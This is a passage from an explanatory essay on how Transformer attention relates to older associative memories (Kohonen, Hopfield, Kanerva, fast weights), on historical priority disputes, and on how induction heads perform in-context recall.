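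Poggio argues that this makes kernel methods and the early hetero-associative memories closer to attention than Hopfield's network is. Kernel regression does describe a single lookup better, because it has separate keys and values from the start and takes only one step. Poggio also reports an experiment in which kernel units replaced both the attention and the feed-forward parts of a small image-recognition Transformer. Accuracy fell slightly, from 75.61 to 75.12 per cent on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and from 49.90 to 48.30 per cent on a version with 100 classes.

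### Kanerva's memory

In 1988 Pentti Kanerva described sparse distributed memory, which spreads each stored value over many locations and leads to a similar formula. Each location has a fixed address, a long string of bits. To store a pair, the memory adds the value to every location whose address differs from the key by no more than a set number of bits. To recall the value, it sums the contents of every location within the same distance of the query. Each stored value is therefore counted once for every location within that distance of both its key and the query.

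Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, showed that this overlap shrinks almost exponentially as the key and query move apart. For example, with 64-bit addresses, a radius of 5 bits and a location at every possible address, the number of shared locations is:

| Bits that differ between key and query | Shared locations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8,303,633 |
| 2 | 1,274,786 |
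| 4 | 231,076 |
| 6 | 36,022 |
| 8 | 4,102 |
| 10 | 252 |
| 12 | 0 |

An exponential would fall by the same factor at each step. Here the factor is between 5.5 and 6.5 for the first three steps, then rises to about 9 and then 16. The exponential approximation is good for close matches, which have nearly all the weight. For vectors of length one, the number of differing bits corresponds to a dot product, so dividing each overlap by the total gives approximately softmax weights.

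The argument requires normalised vectors and a suitable $\beta$. Bricken and Pehlevan checked $\beta$ in translation models that normalise their queries and keys and learn $\beta$ during training. The learned values ranged from 10 to 25, between those that suit Kanerva's memory for noisy cues and those that suit it for clean cues. This suggests that the models learn a suitable $\beta$, but the comparison values assume random patterns. The theory also implies that normalising queries and keys should help, but other researchers had already introduced this technique in 2020. When Bricken and Pehlevan normalised the value vectors of a GPT-2 model as well, its performance did not change.

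### Similarity, separation and projection

Millidge and colleagues put these memories into one scheme with three operations. A memory measures the similarity between the query and each stored key, exaggerates the differences between the scores (separation), and uses the results to combine the stored values (projection):

$$z = P \cdot \text{sep}\big(\text{sim}(M, q)\big)$$

Here the rows of $M$ are the keys and the columns of $P$ are the values.

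| Memory | Similarity | Separation | Returned patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohonen's matrix | Dot product | None | Separate values |
| Hopfield's network, one pass | Dot product | None | The stored patterns |
| Kanerva's memory | Number of differing bits | Threshold | Separate values or the stored patterns |
| Krotov and Hopfield's network | Dot product | Power | The stored patterns |
| Ramsauer's network | Dot product | Softmax | The stored patterns |
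| Attention | Dot product | Softmax | Separate values |

(Hopfield's network also takes the sign of the result.)

This scheme makes the exponential capacity look less important. If separation picked the highest score, a memory could correctly return any number of distinct patterns when queried with exact copies, since each pattern would be its own best match. When queries are damaged, the hard part is finding the right match. Millidge and colleagues tested this by storing images and querying the memory with half of each image blanked out. Similarity based on the sum of absolute differences between pixels recovered more images than the dot product did, especially on Tiny ImageNet, the most varied of their three datasets. In preliminary tests on small Transformers, distance-based similarity was competitive with the dot product, but not clearly better.

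### One step or many

Hopfield's network updates until it reaches a stable state, while an attention head updates once. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one update is enough when the patterns are well separated, but they also found that heads in BERT often average over many tokens. For weights like those in the example with $\beta = 3$, a single update gives a clearly different result from updating until the state is stable.

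Repeating the step in a real Transformer is not straightforward either. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) points out that the formula matches a head exactly when there is a single head and the matrices that produce queries, keys and values leave vectors unchanged. In practice, these matrices are learned and each layer has its own, so the layers are not successive updates of one memory. There is therefore no reason to expect a single known energy to fall from layer to layer.

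A better reply is that settling is not always desirable. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (2025) studies a network that receives clean examples and a noisy vector, and must estimate the clean vector behind it. The best estimate is usually an average of the plausible answers, weighted by their probabilities, rather than a copy of one example. The trained attention layer came close to this estimate in a single step, which is equivalent to one step down an energy landscape built from the examples. Further steps could move away from the best estimate, which in this task is not an attractor of that landscape.

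For tasks that require retrieving a single item, *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* replaces the softmax with functions that can give poor matches a weight of exactly zero. The softmax always gives them some weight, so it generally approaches a stored pattern without reaching it. The sparse versions can recover the pattern exactly and still have exponential capacity.

### A list that grows

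*Modern Hopfield Networks and Attention for Immune Repertoire Classification* (2020) concludes from the capacity theorem that attention can store and retrieve exponentially many patterns. But a Transformer stores them in its growing list rather than in a fixed set of connections. *Mnemosyne* (2023) makes the same point about the exponential memory of Demircigil and colleagues, which must store every pattern explicitly. With 64 units, $2^{32}$ patterns would take up about 34 gigabytes.

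The capacities of Willshaw's and Hopfield's networks measure how much fits into a fixed number of connections. Ramsauer's theorem concerns how many patterns of a given size a softmax can tell apart, assuming there is room to store them all, so it does not show that attention fits more information into the same space than the older memories did. The theorem still matters for attention because a head with very similar keys cannot pick out the right one, however long its list of keys is.

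Kawata and Suzuki (2026), in *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory*, analyse recall without counting tokens. They treat a long text as a mixture of documents, each with its own distribution of tokens, and prove that a small Transformer can learn to find the document that a query refers to and make a prediction from it. The error depends on the number of training examples, not on the length of the text. However, the proof assumes that the documents have clearly separated labels and that there are no more documents than components in a label, so the number of documents grows only in proportion to the dimension, as it does with orthogonal keys in a matrix.

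### Building the energy in

Some researchers have designed Transformers that do have an energy function. Krotov and colleagues describe the Energy Transformer, which fills in missing parts of images. Its energy has one term for attention and another for a Hopfield-style memory of typical image patches, which replaces the feed-forward network. Both act at the same time, and the same block runs repeatedly until the tokens settle. Its attention term is

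$$E^{\text{att}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t}\ln\sum_{i \neq t}\exp(\beta\, k_i \cdot q_t),$$

summed over the heads.

Every update must lower this energy, which restricts the design. There is no separate value matrix, because the query and key matrices determine what each token receives. Each token also appears in the energy through both its query and its key, so it moves towards the tokens it attends to and is also affected by the tokens that attend to it. Ordinary attention has only the first effect. The second is a problem for a language model that predicts from left to right, because it would let later words alter earlier ones.

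*NRGPT* (2025) addresses this by giving each token its own energy, which depends on the other tokens. The network applies one block repeatedly, which *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026) compares to a Transformer whose layers share the same weights. Under mild conditions, a token's energy falls and levels off once the tokens before it have settled. The network performed well on nested arithmetic and list operations, and tests on Shakespeare and a collection of web text showed that it can also model language. Five years after Ramsauer's paper, the introduction to *NRGPT* still reported no known way to describe the standard GPT design with a well-defined energy. These networks show that attention can be part of a memory that settles, but they are modified Transformers.

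In *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers*, Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) instead start with standard softmax attention and interpret one application as a gradient descent step on an energy. They replace plain gradient descent with faster methods, including one that uses momentum from earlier steps. Their experiments give preliminary support for the resulting forms of attention.

### Practical results

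The first dense memories slightly improved the recognition of handwritten digits. Krotov and Hopfield trained networks with 2,000 stored patterns, and every network with $n = 3$ had an error rate below 1.6 per cent, which was the best published result they had found for comparable methods. Training produced the stored patterns, so the experiment tested the steeper function in a classifier more than it tested recall.

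Ramsauer and colleagues built their network into layers for other models. One task was to determine whether a person had a particular infection from about 300,000 of their immune receptor sequences. On real data, a model with these layers scored 0.832 and a support vector machine, a standard method, scored 0.825, each with an uncertainty of 0.022. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On four smaller tasks that also involved classifying sets of items, the layers came first in three, by 0.3 to 1.5 points out of 100, but scored 64.05 on the fourth, where the best method scored 73.8. They also had the best average rank on 75 small datasets, though their lead over the next three methods was not statistically significant.

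Work that treats attention as an estimate to correct has produced a clearer gain in language modelling. If $A$ is the matrix of attention weights, attention returns $AV$. One method, called twicing, applies the same weights to the error $V - AV$ and adds the result, which gives $(2A - A^2)V$. *Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer* (2026) uses a second set of trained matrices for the correction. Compared with standard attention, this reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, by 6.0 per cent (to 67.9) on a collection of Wikipedia articles and by 5.6 per cent on web text. The corrected model also outperformed twicing and a standard model with slightly more parameters, but all of these models were tiny, with fewer than nine million parameters each.

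## Did attention descend from the older memories?

The papers' dates and reference lists, along with some of the inventors' accounts of how they got the idea, point to machine translation as the main source of attention. Attention's inventors drew little on the older memories, and most of the detailed comparisons with them came years later. Matching formulas alone don't show that one inventor learned from another, because both may have been solving similar problems.

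### A problem in translation

In 2014 the new neural translation systems used an encoder to compress a sentence into one vector of fixed length and a decoder to write the translation from that vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that a single vector was too small for a long sentence, so they kept one for each source word. Before writing each word, the decoder took a softmax-weighted average of these vectors, with weights that depended on what it had written so far.

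They trained both designs on English and French sentences of up to 50 words. The old design scored 17.8 and the new one 26.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. In one long test sentence, a doctor may admit patients based on his status as a health care worker. The old design translated the final phrase as "based on his state of health", whereas the new one translated it correctly.

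"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" describes its attention method as learning to align words in two languages, a standard part of machine translation. The closest precursor it names is Alex Graves's 2013 system for generating handwriting, which moved a window along the text as it wrote. That window could only move forwards, which would be a limitation in translation because words often have to be reordered.

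Dzmitry Bahdanau later described how he arrived at attention in an email to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who published it in December 2024. Bahdanau was an intern in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal and doubted that one vector could hold a whole sentence. He first thought of using two cursors, one moving through the source sentence and the other through the translation. His colleague Kyunghyun Cho recognised this as equivalent to an earlier model by Graves, and the cursor design would have been too hard to build in the five weeks left of the internship. Bahdanau then thought of letting the decoder learn where to look. The idea came partly from translation exercises at school, in which his eyes had moved back and forth between the two texts.

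Cho tells a compatible story in the SuperDataScience podcast episode *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI*. He remembers Bahdanau arriving one morning and explaining the idea step by step on paper. These recollections came years later, but the 2014 paper gives the same motive. Bahdanau does not name any associative memory as an inspiration in his account.

By that account, Bengio added the word "attention" in one of the final drafts. Turing Post's *Who came up with the term "attention"?* also considers Schmidhuber, who had written of "internal spotlights of attention" in 1993. But a shared word is weak evidence that one method came from another.

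### What the papers cited

Five papers lead from the first attention model to the Transformer. They cite the following work on older memories, or on closely related ideas:

| Paper | Older work cited | Reason for citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Bahdanau and colleagues, 2014 | Forcada and Ñeco (1997) | Earlier neural translation |
| Weston and colleagues, 2014 | Haykin's textbook (1994); Schmidhuber (1992, 1993) | Earlier kinds of memory |
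| Graves and colleagues, 2014 | Hopfield (1982); Smolensky (1990); Plate (2003); Kanerva (2009) | Lookup by content; binding values to variables |
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2015 | Taylor (1959); Steinbuch and Piske (1963) | Similarity to one layer of their network |
| Vaswani and colleagues, 2017 | None | |

Forcada and Ñeco's *Recursive hetero-associative memories for translation* describes an early encoder-decoder network that compressed a whole sentence into one vector, the design Bahdanau was trying to avoid. Despite its title, the paper is therefore weak evidence that attention descended from the memories of Willshaw and Kohonen.

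Graves and colleagues acknowledged Hopfield in one sentence, where they called their lookup by content "related to the content-addressing of Hopfield networks". They gave more space to a debate in cognitive science. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had objected that neural networks could not bind variables to values, as a reader does when taking "Mary" as the subject of "Mary spoke to John". Graves and colleagues wrote that their design drew on several replies to this objection, including one by Paul Smolensky, who represented each pairing as the outer product of two vectors and added the products together. The outer-product memory was therefore part of their background through Smolensky's work, though they did not cite Willshaw or Kohonen.

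Weston and colleagues correctly described associative memories as networks that take a key vector and return a value vector, but referred readers to Simon Haykin's textbook for the whole subject. They said their own design differed because it stores each item in a separate slot. They also noted that Schmidhuber's fast weights could serve as a memory.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues cited the earliest precursors. They wrote that Steinbuch and Taylor had used a memory that found the nearest stored vectors and then fitted a model to them. The fitting step does not match Steinbuch's Lernmatrix, but it matches a 1995 paper on robot learning by Christopher Atkeson and Stefan Schaal, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues also cited. Atkeson and Schaal credited Steinbuch and Taylor with nearest-neighbour lookup and added the fitted models themselves, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues probably learned of Steinbuch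 through robotics.

The Transformer paper has 40 references, but none to Hopfield, Willshaw, Kohonen, Steinbuch or fast weights. It does use the phrase "memory keys and values", and it cites a paper by Sukhbaatar and colleagues that mentions Steinbuch. However, Vaswani and colleagues cite that paper for its use of attention in question answering and language modelling, and they do not mention its remark about Steinbuch.

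The first version of attention lacked some of the features that now make it resemble a matrix memory. Bahdanau and colleagues computed each match with a small neural network and used the same vector as both key and value. In 2015, Sukhbaatar and colleagues used dot products and separate vectors for matching and output. Vaswani and colleagues chose the dot product over Bahdanau's method because computers can multiply matrices efficiently, though they suggested that a more sophisticated measure of similarity might work better. Engineering convenience therefore explains at least part of the resemblance to Kohonen's memory.

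A missing citation doesn't prove that an author was unaware of earlier work. Bengio had worked on neural networks since the late 1980s and almost certainly knew about Hopfield networks. People also absorb ideas from lectures and textbooks without remembering where they came from. But none of these five papers presents attention as a development of an older associative memory, not even those whose authors had noticed a similarity.

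### When researchers noticed the resemblance

The idea that attention is a kind of memory appeared soon after attention itself. In his slides for the 2015 machine-learning conference ICLR, Jason Weston described Bahdanau's translator as a memory network whose memory went back only one sentence. Researchers took longer to work out the connection to particular models from earlier decades.

Ba and colleagues compared attention with fast weights in October 2016, eight months before the Transformer paper. In 2019, Yao-Hung Hubert Tsai and colleagues interpreted the Transformer's attention as a form of kernel regression. Ramsauer and colleagues derived the softmax update from a Hopfield-style energy in July 2020. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber matched linear attention to fast weights in February 2021, and Bricken and Pehlevan linked attention to Kanerva's memory that November.

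### Rival family trees

The dates count against a lineage from Hopfield through dense associative memories to attention. Bahdanau and colleagues used a softmax average in 2014, before Krotov and Hopfield published their steeper energies in 2016 and the exponential version followed in 2017. "Hopfield Networks is All You Need", which introduced the network whose update matches the attention formula, appeared only in 2020. Higher-order memories from the 1980s are early enough, but none of the five papers cites them. The best historical evidence for this lineage is the sentence about Hopfield in Graves and colleagues, which shows that one of the groups working on attention in 2014 saw the connection.

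Fast weights are early enough to be an ancestor of attention. Schmidhuber calls his 1991 system an unnormalised linear Transformer, and he is largely right about the algebra. Weston and colleagues also knew of this work. But his system matches linear attention, which researchers developed as an alternative that needs less computation, after the Transformer had already succeeded with the softmax.

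The Transformer paper does draw on other work from Schmidhuber's laboratory. Vaswani and colleagues cite the LSTM and a 2001 paper that Schmidhuber co-wrote on why recurrent networks have trouble learning links between distant items. They use the 2001 paper to argue for attention, which connects any two positions in a single step.

Poggio traces a third lineage, from Willshaw, Kohonen and Palm through kernel methods to attention, and includes his own work from 1973 and 1975. That work added products of key components to Kohonen's memory, and using all products up to degree $k$ is equivalent to comparing two keys $x$ and $x'$ with the polynomial kernel

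$$K(x, x') = (1 + x \cdot x')^k,$$

apart from constant factors on the products. In the late 1980s, radial basis function networks used distance instead, giving more weight to stored points near the input. In 1990 Poggio and Federico Girosi let training adjust how these networks measured distance. The trained query and key matrices do a similar job in attention.

This lineage is strongest as an account of the mathematics of a single lookup. It is weaker as history, because Poggio argues from similar formulas and offers no citations or testimony to show influence. He also writes both that Transformers "follow directly from the classical theory" and that deep learning "rediscovered" associative memory. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if the inventors rediscovered the idea, they did not get it from the classical theory. Graves's handwriting system offers a little documentary support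 for the lineage, since Bahdanau cited it and it used Gaussian kernels to weight characters. However, those kernels depended on position in the text, not on the similarity between a query and a key.

The documentary evidence is strongest for machine translation as the origin of attention. Bahdanau's 2014 paper describes the translation problem that attention was meant to solve and shows that it improved the results, and his own account agrees. *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer, cites that paper and also begins with translation. But translation doesn't explain everything, because the designers of memory networks and the Neural Turing Machine were explicitly trying to build memories. Weston notes in his ICLR slides that the Neural Turing Machine paper appeared online five days after *Memory Networks*, so the two projects must have developed largely in parallel. Bahdanau's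 paper had come out the month before. He later said that the Neural Turing Machine contained exactly the same idea as his own system, reached for a different reason.

### Who invented the recurrent memory?

There is a similar dispute about Hopfield's own network. In October 2024 Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' announcement, *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), credits Hopfield with inventing a network that saves and recreates patterns, and explains the network in terms of the energy of a system of atomic spins. It does not mention any earlier recurrent memory.

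Shun'ichi Amari had described one in 1972. His networks consisted of two-state threshold units with feedback, and they learned by a Hebbian rule. In the simplest case, this gives the same outer-product matrix that Hopfield used. Amari worked out conditions under which a network could hold many patterns as stable states and recall them despite noise. He also stored sequences, by using each pattern as the key for the next:

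$$W = \sum_{\mu} \xi^{\mu+1} (\xi^{\mu})^{\top}$$

Such a network can step through the sequence if all its units update together, as Amari's did. In 1982 Hopfield tried adding a term of this kind to a network whose units updated at random times, but he could not produce sequences longer than four states, and even those were unreliable.

The physicist William Little published a different model in 1974. His units also had two states and updated together, but they fired probabilistically, much as atoms in a warm magnet flip at random. Little asked when a pattern of activity could persist far longer than the firing of a single cell. He found that the condition was analogous to the one for long-range order in the Ising model of magnetism. This comparison between neural networks and magnets appeared eight years before Hopfield's paper, but Little did not give a rule for storing chosen patterns.

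Hopfield's 1982 paper cited Little's paper and papers by Amari from 1977 and 1978 as earlier work on the same broad question. Hopfield wrote that his model and Little's had "limited formal similarity", because Little's depended on synchronous processing and the timing of spikes. He credited the storage rule to Leon Cooper and colleagues, and cited Longuet-Higgins and Kohonen on linear memories. He did not cite Amari's 1972 paper, Nakano's auto-associative memory from the same year, Willshaw, Steinbuch or Grossberg. He seems to have made only passing use of some of the other sources he cited. For example, he cited Palm's 1980 analysis of the binary matrix memory in a sentence about computer hardware, and Marr's theory of the cerebellum as a reference on neuroanatomy.

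The neural network theorist Stephen Grossberg, in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, a message to a mailing list in October 2024, objected to the award. He said that between 1967 and 1972 he had introduced the equation behind Hopfield's graded network of 1984, and that he and Michael Cohen had published an energy function for it in 1983. Cohen and Grossberg studied networks of the form

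$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i(x_i)\Big[\,b_i(x_i) - \sum_j c_{ij}\,d_j(x_j)\Big],$$

with $c_{ij} = c_{ji}$. Setting $a_i = 1/C_i$, $b_i(x_i) = -x_i/R_i$, $c_{ij} = -W_{ij}$ and $d_j = g$ gives Hopfield's 1984 equation. Grossberg therefore has a good case for priority on the graded network.

His case against the 1982 paper is weaker. Sara Solla, a physicist and neuroscientist, replied on the list that Hopfield's paper had appeared in April 1982, while the journal received Cohen and Grossberg's manuscript that August. Grossberg answered that he and Cohen had tried to submit it in 1980 to another journal, which then stopped publishing. That may be true, but the published record cannot confirm it. Solla also pointed out that Hopfield's paper had 27,946 citations and Cohen and Grossberg's had 3,344. Grossberg replied that discovery is different from marketing, and he was right about this, since citation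 counts measure influence and cannot show who was first.

In a December 2024 report, Schmidhuber objected that Amari had published the learning network first, using an architecture that went back to Wilhelm Lenz and Ernst Ising's work on magnets in the 1920s, and accused the laureates of failing to credit earlier work. Hopfield did not cite Amari's 1972 paper, but the omission doesn't show whether he knew about it. Lenz and Ising supplied the physics of interacting spins but did not propose a memory.

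People who name Amari as a predecessor point to different papers. *This is not physics!* (2024), a physicist's blog post defending the prize, quotes a correspondent who traces Hopfield's network to Amari's 1977 work, which Hopfield did cite. The blogger says he knows of no priority claim by Amari himself.

The announcement's claim that Hopfield invented the network is too strong, but he did provide theory that others built on. Amari had found conditions under which stored patterns are stable, and Hopfield used an energy function to show that a symmetric network would settle from any starting state. The link with spin glasses then let physicists analyse the network with tools they already had, as Amit and colleagues soon did. Hinton also built the Boltzmann machine on Hopfield's network, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes.

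### Steinbuch and repeated rediscovery

Steinbuch received much less recognition. In their obituary, *1917 Karl Steinbuch 2005*, Widrow, Hartenstein and Hecht-Nielsen (2005) write that few people noticed his 1961 paper on the Lernmatrix at first because it was in German. They also report a lasting feeling in Germany that the rest of the world never gave him enough attention. A 1995 German article called him an unjustly forgotten pioneer.

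Language can only be part of the reason. Steinbuch and his colleague Uwe Piske published an account in English in 1963. Bernard Widrow, who had developed a trainable network called ADALINE, invited Steinbuch to Stanford in 1964, and the two published a comparison of their designs in English the following year. Kohonen discussed the Lernmatrix in 1972. Yet only one of the five papers that lead from the first attention model to the Transformer cites Steinbuch.

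By 1970, the Edinburgh group had remarked that people in diverse fields had "converged upon the same general ideas". In 1972, Kohonen, Anderson, Nakano and Amari all published memories based on correlations. Specialist journals kept some of these researchers apart, but the papers by Steinbuch and Piske, Kohonen, and Amari all appeared in the same engineering journal. Hopfield, a physicist who published in a general science journal, cited none of these three papers.

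Later researchers seem to have learned of the older work more through books than through the original papers. Hopfield cited Kohonen through two books, and Weston and colleagues relied on Haykin's textbook. Someone who learns about associative memory from a textbook may know the idea well without knowing who had it first.

Some of the rediscovery is probably weak evidence about how well researchers communicated. Multiplying the activities of two units and adding up the results is one of the simplest ways to record that they were active together, so several people could easily think of it independently. Similarly, anyone who wants to train a network by gradient descent to choose from a list has good reason to try a weighted average.

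The groups working in 2014 learned of each other's work quickly. Graves and colleagues cited Bahdanau's paper within two months of its release, and the published version of *Memory Networks* discusses the other two systems. Online preprints made new work easy to find, but they did not lead these groups back to Willshaw's net or Kohonen's original paper.

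## How does an induction head recall?

Unlike attention, which people invented, the induction head develops without being designed as a Transformer learns to predict text. Elhage and colleagues worked out its mechanism by analysing the weights of small trained models. An induction head needs another head to prepare the information before it can complete "Mrs" with "Dursley".

### The circuit on a short string

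*An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (Abbott and Machta, 2026) uses strings such as "a1 e5 c3 a?". Each letter is a cue and the digit after it is the item, so the answer here is 1. If we count each letter and digit as one token and ignore the spaces, the network has to predict the eighth token from the first seven.

In the first layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the position before it and copies information about that token forward. At position 2, which holds the 1, it adds a mark that means "preceded by a". The information about the 1 itself remains, because each layer adds its output to the vector already there. In the second layer, the induction head makes its keys from these marks and its query from the final a:

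| Position | Token | Mark from the first layer | Match with the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | none | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | preceded by a | 1 |
| 3 | e | preceded by 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | preceded by e | 0 |
| 5 | c | preceded by 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | preceded by c | 0 |
| 7 | a | preceded by 3 | 0 |

Only position 2 matches. The value there describes that position's token, 1, so the head copies this information to position 7, where it raises the probability of 1 as the next token.

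The softmax also gives some weight to the six positions that don't match. If a match scores $\beta$ and the others score 0, position 2 gets a weight of $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+6)$, which is 31 per cent for $\beta = 1$ and 96 per cent for $\beta = 5$. Without the marks, the query would match positions 1 and 7, which contain an a, and the head would copy a instead of 1.

This basic circuit gives recent pairs no more weight than earlier ones. In "a1 e5 a3 a?", positions 2 and 6 match equally well, so the head returns an even mixture of 1 and 3. To give the 3 more weight, it would also need information about position.

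### Matching and copying

An attention head has a fourth trained matrix, $W_O$, which converts the weighted average of the values into a vector that the head can add to the one at the current position. Elhage and colleagues group the four matrices into two pairs. The query and key matrices determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it adds as a result. Leaving out the scaling factor, the score of position $i$ for a query at position $t$, and what position $i$ contributes if the head attends to it, are

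$$\text{score} = x_t^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_i, \qquad \text{contribution} = W_O W_V\, x_i.$$

Let $e_a$ and $e_1$ be the vectors for the tokens a and 1, and let $\Phi$ be the matrix that the previous-token head applies to whatever it copies. After the first layer, the vector at position 2 is $e_1 + \Phi e_a$. The matching pair must respond to $\Phi e_a$ and ignore $e_1$, while the copying pair must do the reverse. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, give a set of matrices that does this, following earlier work by Alberto Bietti and colleagues. The query matrix leaves vectors unchanged, and the key matrix is

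$$W_K = \sum_{c} e_c\,(\Phi e_c)^{\top},$$

where the sum runs over the tokens that can serve as cues. This is an outer-product memory in the trained weights, but all it stores is that the mark "preceded by a" goes with the token a, and likewise for every other cue. The copying matrices link each token to itself. Neither pair of matrices contains the link between a and 1, which exists only in the vector at position 2 while the network is processing this string. That is why the head can recall pairs that never appeared in training.

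It also shows why an earlier layer must build the key. In the first layer, the vector at position 2 contains no information about the a before it, so no choice of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can recover that information.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes both the method above and another way to divide the work between two layers. In the second method, the first-layer head finds the earlier copy of the current token and retrieves its position. For the final a in the example, this is position 1. The second-layer head shifts this forward by one, attends to position 2 and copies the token there, which is 1. The Neural Turing Machine used a similar combination of lookup and shift. This kind of induction head puts the extra information in the query instead of the key, and it works only if the vectors record positions. Olsson and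 colleagues report evidence of it in GPT-2, but the models they trained themselves could not use it because their vectors contained no positions.

How a network encodes position also affects the first version. In Wang and Sato's analysis of an early step in training, a network that labels positions 1, 2, 3 and so on learns to link each position $t$ to the one before it, with a strength roughly proportional to $1/t$. The previous-token head then makes only faint marks late in a long text, and the induction head misses pairs there. If the network encodes the distance between tokens instead, the link is equally strong everywhere.

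### One layer and two

Elhage and colleagues studied Transformers with attention layers but no feed-forward networks. In their one-layer models, each head relates three tokens: an earlier one, the current one and a possible next one. For instance, an earlier "keep" can make "mind" more likely after "in" and "bay" more likely after "at". The earlier and current tokens determine how strongly the head attends to the earlier one, and the earlier and next tokens determine how that attention changes the prediction. Neither step uses all three tokens, so a single head that learns "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

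These models have crude recall. In one of them, 10 of the 12 heads seemed mainly to copy earlier tokens, but only to places where the training data made those tokens plausible. Such a head might repeat "Dursley" after "Mrs" if it had learned that the two go together, but it would help much less with an invented surname.

In a two-layer model, several second-layer heads, called induction heads, used the output of a first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token. Elhage and colleagues tested them on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help predict the next token. From the second repeat onwards, the induction heads attended to the correct next token. When a token had not occurred before, they attended to a special token at the start of the text and added almost nothing.

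The weights also fitted this explanation. A matrix that matches tokens with themselves, or copies them, should have mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that it tends to preserve a vector's direction instead of reversing it. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that positive eigenvalues do not prove that a matrix copies, but it is unlikely that every induction head would have them by coincidence.

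The circuit is more complicated than it first appeared. A software bug had hidden some connections between heads, and the corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a test of how much the simple description leaves out. His group replaced a head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much this recovered of the performance lost when the head was removed. For the previous-token head, the idealised version recovered 99 per cent. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and the start token recovered about 65 per cent. Including matches of two tokens in a row raised this to about 75 per cent, which left about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained.

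### Why one layer is not enough

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that no one-layer Transformer can do the task on long inputs unless it is very large. Their version of the task asks for the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token.

The proof divides the input between two people, Alice and Bob. The input is a string like "a1 e5 c3 a?", except that every digit is 0 or 1. Both know that the string ends in a. Alice knows the $k$ digits. Bob knows the letters, so he knows the position of the digit after the earlier a, but not its value. He has to name that digit after a single message from Alice. She doesn't know which digit he needs, so her message must contain at least $k$ bits.

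Now suppose that a one-layer Transformer can solve the task. Each head's output at the final a is a weighted average over all the tokens. A digit's part in that average depends on the digit, its position and the final a, but not on the letter before it. Alice can therefore calculate the digits' share by herself, and Bob can calculate the letters' share. To combine them, Bob needs only the weighted average of Alice's values and the logarithm of their total weight. With $h$ heads, vectors of $m$ numbers and $p$ bits per number, Alice can send this in $C\,hmp$ bits, where $C$ is a constant. That must be at least $k$, so for a string of $n = 2k+1$ tokens,

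$$hmp \;\geq\; \frac{k}{C} = \frac{n-1}{2C}.$$

The size of the network must grow in proportion to the length of the text. The argument fails for two layers because the first layer can change the vector at each digit based on the letter before it, so Alice can no longer calculate her share without Bob.

The proof allows any encoding of tokens and positions, and any calculation on the final vector after the attention step, so adding a feed-forward network at the end would not help. It assumes that numbers have limited precision and that the network must answer correctly for every string. A large one-layer model could still answer correctly on short strings. The theorem therefore does not fully explain why the one-layer models that people train fail to learn induction. That failure may also depend on which solutions gradient descent can find.

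Two layers need far less, because the number of heads and the length of the vectors can stay fixed and the precision needs to grow only with the logarithm of the text's length, as long as there are no more distinct tokens than positions. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that one head per layer is enough, with no feed-forward networks. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the result for two layers to heads that match any fixed number of preceding tokens instead of one.

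### From toy models to large ones

Olsson and colleagues followed induction heads through the training of 34 Transformers, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. Reading the circuit from the weights was impractical in models with feed-forward networks, so they identified induction heads by behaviour, requiring each to both match and copy. To score matching, they repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and measured how much each head attended to the token that had followed the current one in earlier repeats. To score copying, they measured whether a head's attention to a token raised that token's probability more than the probabilities of other tokens.

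In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, which was only 1 or 2 per cent of the way through for the large models. Over the same period, in-context learning, measured as the fall in loss from the 50th token to the 500th, rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A fall of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. The change produced a visible bump in the curve of average training loss. The one-layer models had no bump and no induction heads.

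During this period, for example, a model became much better at predicting the last piece of "Dursleys" when the name came up again in the opening of the first Harry Potter book. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs".

The two changes happen together, but they could plausibly have a common cause. Apart from a set of small models trained on a different collection of text, all the models saw much the same data in the same order. Larger models also have room for other combinations of heads, which could form at the same time and contribute to in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues therefore tried two interventions.

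The first made induction heads easier to form. They let each head mix the key at every position with the key from the position before, in a proportion set by training:

$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; \alpha\,k_j + (1-\alpha)\,k_{j-1}$$

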